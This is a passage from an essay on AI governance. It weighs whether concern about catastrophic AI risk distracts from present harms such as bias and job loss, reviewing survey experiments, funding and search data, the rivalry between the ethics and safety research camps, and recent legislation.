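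Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways the groups can deal with each other: confrontation, avoidance, "compartmentalized coexistence", and work on shared problems, which they recommend. The EU AI Act and Anthropic's frameworks look most like coexistence, with separate rules for separate concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think coexistence can leave no one responsible for problems that concern both groups. This could happen with a frontier model that many employers use to rank applicants. A regulator of frontier models might test it only for weapons risks, and a regulator of hiring might never get access to it. When the groups want incompatible policies, they accept that research will not settle the matter and that political negotiation has to begin.

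### Power concentration as a rival explanation

The coverage claim is most plausible if AI harms mostly come from too many people having access to dangerous tools. On a rival account, they come from too much power being concentrated in AI companies, large employers and governments, which make decisions for millions of people who cannot refuse or appeal, and take risks that mainly harm others. It then matters less whether AI is close to superintelligence or is unreliable and oversold, because the same companies build it either way and a lack of accountability lets them be careless. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly ask whether bias today and loss of control in the future could be points on one scale of unequal power and lost human agency.

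This account explains harm from ordinary use much better than the spread of capabilities does. The Dutch tax authority could ruin families over a missing document, and patients had no say in what the hospital's software predicted. The account can also explain a takeover, if a company builds a system it cannot control and nobody outside the company has the authority to stop it.

Concentrated power is a poor explanation for misuse. Many scammers and makers of fake sexual images have little power until a tool gives them some, and the same would be true of a lone attacker who started a pandemic. Blaming concentrated power for those harms too would stretch the idea so far that it no longer suggested a remedy.

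The two accounts recommend many of the same policies. Audits, liability, disclosure and protection for whistleblowers all make powerful organisations easier to challenge, and may also catch a dangerous model. The accounts conflict over who should hold capable models. Controls on spread reduce the number of people who could misuse a model, but they give each remaining holder more influence. A pause would take some power from the leading companies, but would need government agencies strong enough to enforce it.

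A law can reduce this conflict by limiting the power of the people who enforce it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a provisional order against a model would expire after 45 days, and a final order after 90 days unless officials made a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a hearing where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. These limits would answer some of the complaints about the secretive export order against Anthropic in June. They would protect developers from officials but do much less for a worker or patient who wants to challenge how a developer's customers use the model.

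## Does concern about catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

Two policies can be compatible and still compete for the same money, staff and legislative time. Many people who work on discrimination, privacy or labour rights think warnings about extinction have taken attention away from harms AI already causes. If they are right, a campaign for controls on the spread of AI capabilities could leave the victims of those harms worse off, even if the controls did no damage.

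### The distraction claim

The complaint that concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms became common in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google to warn about AI. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that people should recognise when science fiction is "dressed up as science" and attend to the problems of today. At the end of May, leading scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

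In June 2023, the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes their reasons. They compared talk of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand, and thought the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price, a philosopher, answers that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reply to the advice to stop talking about doomsday, but it doesn't settle whether such talk draws attention away from present harms.

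*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) argues that people give extinction too much weight because it makes headlines. It says the loudest warnings come from technology leaders, who have a financial interest in AI, and from longtermists, and that both groups are largely white men in rich countries. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Jecker says most people in the industry needn't worry about losing a job or loan to a biased algorithm. The paper argues that the focus on extinction leads people to neglect bias, false output, misinformation, lost privacy and the displacement of human artists. Jecker and colleagues still want people to consider extinction, but alongside these harms, other global dangers and AI's benefits.

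Jecker and colleagues argue that attention has shifted but do not measure the shift. One survey they cite is slight evidence against their claim. In a 2023 Nature poll of 1,600 scientists about AI in research, 58% said that AI tools could entrench bias or discrimination, and most respondents' concerns were about the near term. Those scientists were evidently still concerned about present harms, though the poll asked only about AI in science.

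### What would count as evidence

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the distraction claim into two steps. Talk of existential risk must have some effect, such as more hype and investment, and that effect must reduce work on present harms. Either step could fail. For example, investment and alarm both grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the release may have caused both.

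It isn't obvious whether concern about catastrophe reduces or increases attention to present harms. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, compares two possibilities. If the total attention paid to AI's effects on society is fixed, more attention to extinction means less for discrimination and other harms. But warnings about extinction might also increase the total, and some of the extra attention could go to other harms.

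Imagine a newspaper that prints 100 articles a year on the harms of AI, 80 of them about present harms. After the warnings of 2023 it prints 200, of which 120 are about present harms. Their share has fallen from 80% to 60%, but the number of articles has risen by half. Whether the warnings distracted the editors depends on what they would otherwise have printed:

distraction = attention present harms would have had without the warnings − attention they got

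If ChatGPT alone would have doubled the coverage and left the shares unchanged, present harms would have had 160 articles, so the warnings reduced that number by 40. If total coverage would have stayed at 100 articles without the warnings, they led to 40 more articles about present harms. Comparing the figures before and after the warnings can't distinguish these cases. An experiment can, because researchers randomly choose who sees a warning.

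### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), reports the largest such test. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of the writing would be similar across groups. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these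 were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, which would fall if the headlines distracted people from those harms.

| Study | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
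|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Impact if they happened | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Impact if they happened | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

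A P-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment accounts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance alone.

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly misses the threshold. This fall was probably chance, because it did not recur in the third study, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one. The clearest effect on immediate harms is the rise in the first study, which looks like spillover, but this effect was weaker in the third study.

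In the third study, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though an existential harm would mean the end of humanity. The impact question may have measured general worry more than the size of the harm.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job loss, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can rate every harm ten out of ten, but a Senate committee can't use the same afternoon for both bioweapons and hiring tools. The first two studies also asked people to rank harms and to sign a petition, which are closer to real choices, but the article's main text reports only the ratings. A single session also can't show how years of coverage affect people, or how a foundation's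 trustees divide a budget. Hoes is suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's summary, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

Friedrich found a similar result in a smaller survey experiment with students in 2023. According to BlueDot Impact, students he first prompted to think about AI safety gave more support to solving AI ethics problems. Students who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about AI ethics.

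### Grunewald's five kinds of evidence

In December 2023, Erich Grunewald, a researcher in AI governance, looked for real-world evidence that concern about catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. He says that he is closer to the people worried about extinction, and that each of his five kinds of evidence is weak by itself. Häggström thinks the results show that AI ethics gained substantially that year, but that there are too many other possible causes to say why.

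Policy is the most relevant of the five because the critics were worried about regulation. President Biden's executive order on AI that October came after months of warnings about extinction, but it still addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and has criticized the focus on hypothetical harms, called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, elections and workers' rights.

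The British government's AI Safety Summit in November suggests that concern about catastrophe does draw attention away from present harms. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to the other harms. Grunewald accepts the summit as some evidence, but gives it less weight than the executive order because summits naturally deal with global dangers. The order now looks less reassuring, since President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

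Grunewald's evidence on funding comes from grants by two foundations, Ford and MacArthur. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Ford's grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. MacArthur gave that institute $1 million in 2021, and Grunewald lists no new MacArthur grant to it in 2023. In November 2023 ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but didn't say over how many years.

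These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but not much else. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so they may have planned some of these grants before the alarm began. The organisations might also have received more without the alarm. A better test would follow the whole budgets of many funders over several years, including what they spend on catastrophic risk.

For search interest, Grunewald used Google data from January 2022 onwards and estimated how searches for 14 topics changed with searches about existential risk, after allowing for general interest in AI. Most of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Four were not:

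| Search topic | Change per standard deviation of interest in existential risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily M. Bender, a critic of AI hype | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

By his estimates, searches for two of the four terms rose and searches for the other two fell. Grunewald treats copyright as the one possible exception to his conclusion, and rightly adds that people search for "copyright" for many reasons unrelated to AI. But the small fall for "AI ethics", the most relevant term, also counts against his conclusion. Searches for "AI ethics" still rose over the period as a whole, much as the newspaper's articles did. The estimates depend on his assumption that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, which he admits is unlikely.

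Twitter follower counts are weaker evidence. Critics of AI companies gained followers at least as fast during the alarm as before it, and Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan gained many at once. But a public quarrel tends to attract an audience for both sides, and following someone takes almost no effort. Extra followers may also have no effect on budgets or laws.

The comparison with environmentalism is the weakest evidence. People sometimes argue that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Over the past decade, exposure to outdoor pollution has fallen in richer countries and stayed terrible in poorer ones. Grunewald points out that it could have fallen in rich countries even if climate change had distracted people from it. He also thinks the comparison is imperfect because few environmentalists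 care only about present harms, whereas many people who work on AI do.

Grunewald concludes that people should argue about the size of the risks instead of whether warnings about extinction distract from other problems. If the chance of extinction is negligible, the warnings waste time even if they take nothing from other causes. If it is several per cent, drawing some attention away from those causes may be justified. That debate would help a government decide how much attention each problem deserves, but a campaigner against biased hiring tools still needs to know whether the warnings make her work harder.

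### How the two camps formed

Part of the dispute is about how two groups of researchers have treated each other. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe what they call ideological sorting, in which people's opinions on many separate questions are forced into two opposing sets. Someone who worries about rogue AI then seems to belong with longtermists and technology companies, and someone who worries about bias seems committed to thinking that AI is overhyped.

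AI ethics grew out of research on algorithmic fairness and the social study of technology, while AI safety grew out of older questions about controlling machines. Many AI safety researchers came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. Many members of each group had little contact with the other. When the open letters of 2023 brought both groups into the news, much of what each heard from the other was hostile. Some ethics researchers dismissed fears of extinction as a fetish or a religion, and some safety researchers dismissed bias as a "pet issue".

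Sorting is bad for people whose views don't fit either side, such as someone who takes both rogue AI and biased policing seriously. Bristow and colleagues think such people are useful because they can act as "surprising validators", who admit when the other side has a point. As the sides harden, fewer people are willing to admit this. Bristow and colleagues also think the media exaggerate the conflict, and that researchers who believe the exaggeration may make it come true.

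The ethics camp's complaint about resources covers more than media attention. Its members see the safety camp as better organised, better at recruiting students and better at placing sympathetic people in influential jobs. Some also suffered professionally for raising algorithmic harms, often at companies that now spend heavily on safety. Even if a survey found that the public was not distracted, that would not address these complaints. Readers can't check every detail of the account, because Bristow and colleagues withheld some references to protect individuals.

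Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, thinks ethics researchers are more hostile to safety researchers than the other way round. Ethics researchers often ask safety researchers to be quieter, he says, but he has hardly ever heard safety researchers ask the same of them. He offers some psychological explanations, which he admits are speculative. Ethics researchers may have begun calling extinction "science fiction" to sound sensible, and come to believe it by repeating it. Those who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle with a danger that would kill everyone equally. He also blames his own side for talking about people in the distant future when it could have talked about people alive today.

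A simpler explanation for the lopsidedness is that people complain about distraction when they think they are losing attention, and in 2023 the safety camp was gaining it. Häggström's search for psychological motives is also one-sided, since safety researchers have careers and friendships that depend on the danger being real. His claim that the critics rarely give reasons is too broad. Richards and colleagues, for example, argued in some detail that a superintelligent AI would depend on people to keep it running.

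Häggström is more persuasive about a third group, the accelerationists, who fear that regulation will slow AI down. Any two of the three groups can look like allies against the other. In a public debate in June 2023, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the ethics researcher Melanie Mitchell argued together that AI poses no existential risk. Émile Torres, another critic, groups safety researchers with accelerationists because both come from movements that hoped to build superintelligence. Häggström would prefer ethics and safety researchers to unite against the accelerationists, because both want companies to be more careful. If accelerationists persuade a government to drop its rules, both groups lose, even though neither has drawn attention away from the other's cause.

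### The public, researchers and lawmakers

The best evidence that concern about catastrophe doesn't distract from present harms is about the public. Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that extinction doesn't hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They think messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure.

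Campaigners who take that advice will bring more publicity to present harms, but they may not do much else about them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that either camp may use the other's concerns as cover while keeping its own priorities. An advertisement about lonely teenagers and chatbots could help pass a law that deals only with bioweapons.

Researchers have also kept publishing work on present harms. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted papers on safety or ethics at 12 major conferences from 2020 to 2025. They classified 2,959 as purely about ethics, 2,874 as purely about safety and 609 as mixed. The yearly total rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. The ethics and safety totals cover the whole period, so the ethics share could have fallen recently. Many of the papers they counted as safety, such as those on making models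 robust to unusual data, also have little to do with extinction.

The two fields remain fairly separate socially, since 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. But 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so many researchers don't fit the stereotype of either camp.

A survey question that forced a choice gives a better idea of experts' priorities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts which three of 24 risks worried them most for the period to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8% of them, the centralisation of power by 23.5%, and disinformation by 22.1%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. No risk dominated, and the top three included both catastrophic and social harms.

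Lawmakers are harder to study, and their attention is probably what the critics care about most. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the Zurich experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap". A House of Lords committee said that exaggerated fears about threats to human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

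American legislation offers mixed evidence of distraction. The states' 2025 AI laws covered present harms as well as rogue AI, while the three leading bills in Congress concentrate on the most advanced models. Concern about catastrophe may have drawn Congress's attention away from present harms, but Congress had not passed a general law on biased algorithms before the 2023 warnings about catastrophe either. To find out whether it was distracted, someone would have to establish what the same committees and staff would otherwise have worked on.

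Negotiators can also trade away protections against present harms without forgetting about those harms. In September 2026, negotiators considered giving up state AI laws in exchange for a federal power to block dangerous models. A senator who knew about biased hiring tools could still have accepted that trade. Polls showing that voters still cared about discrimination would not necessarily have saved the state laws.
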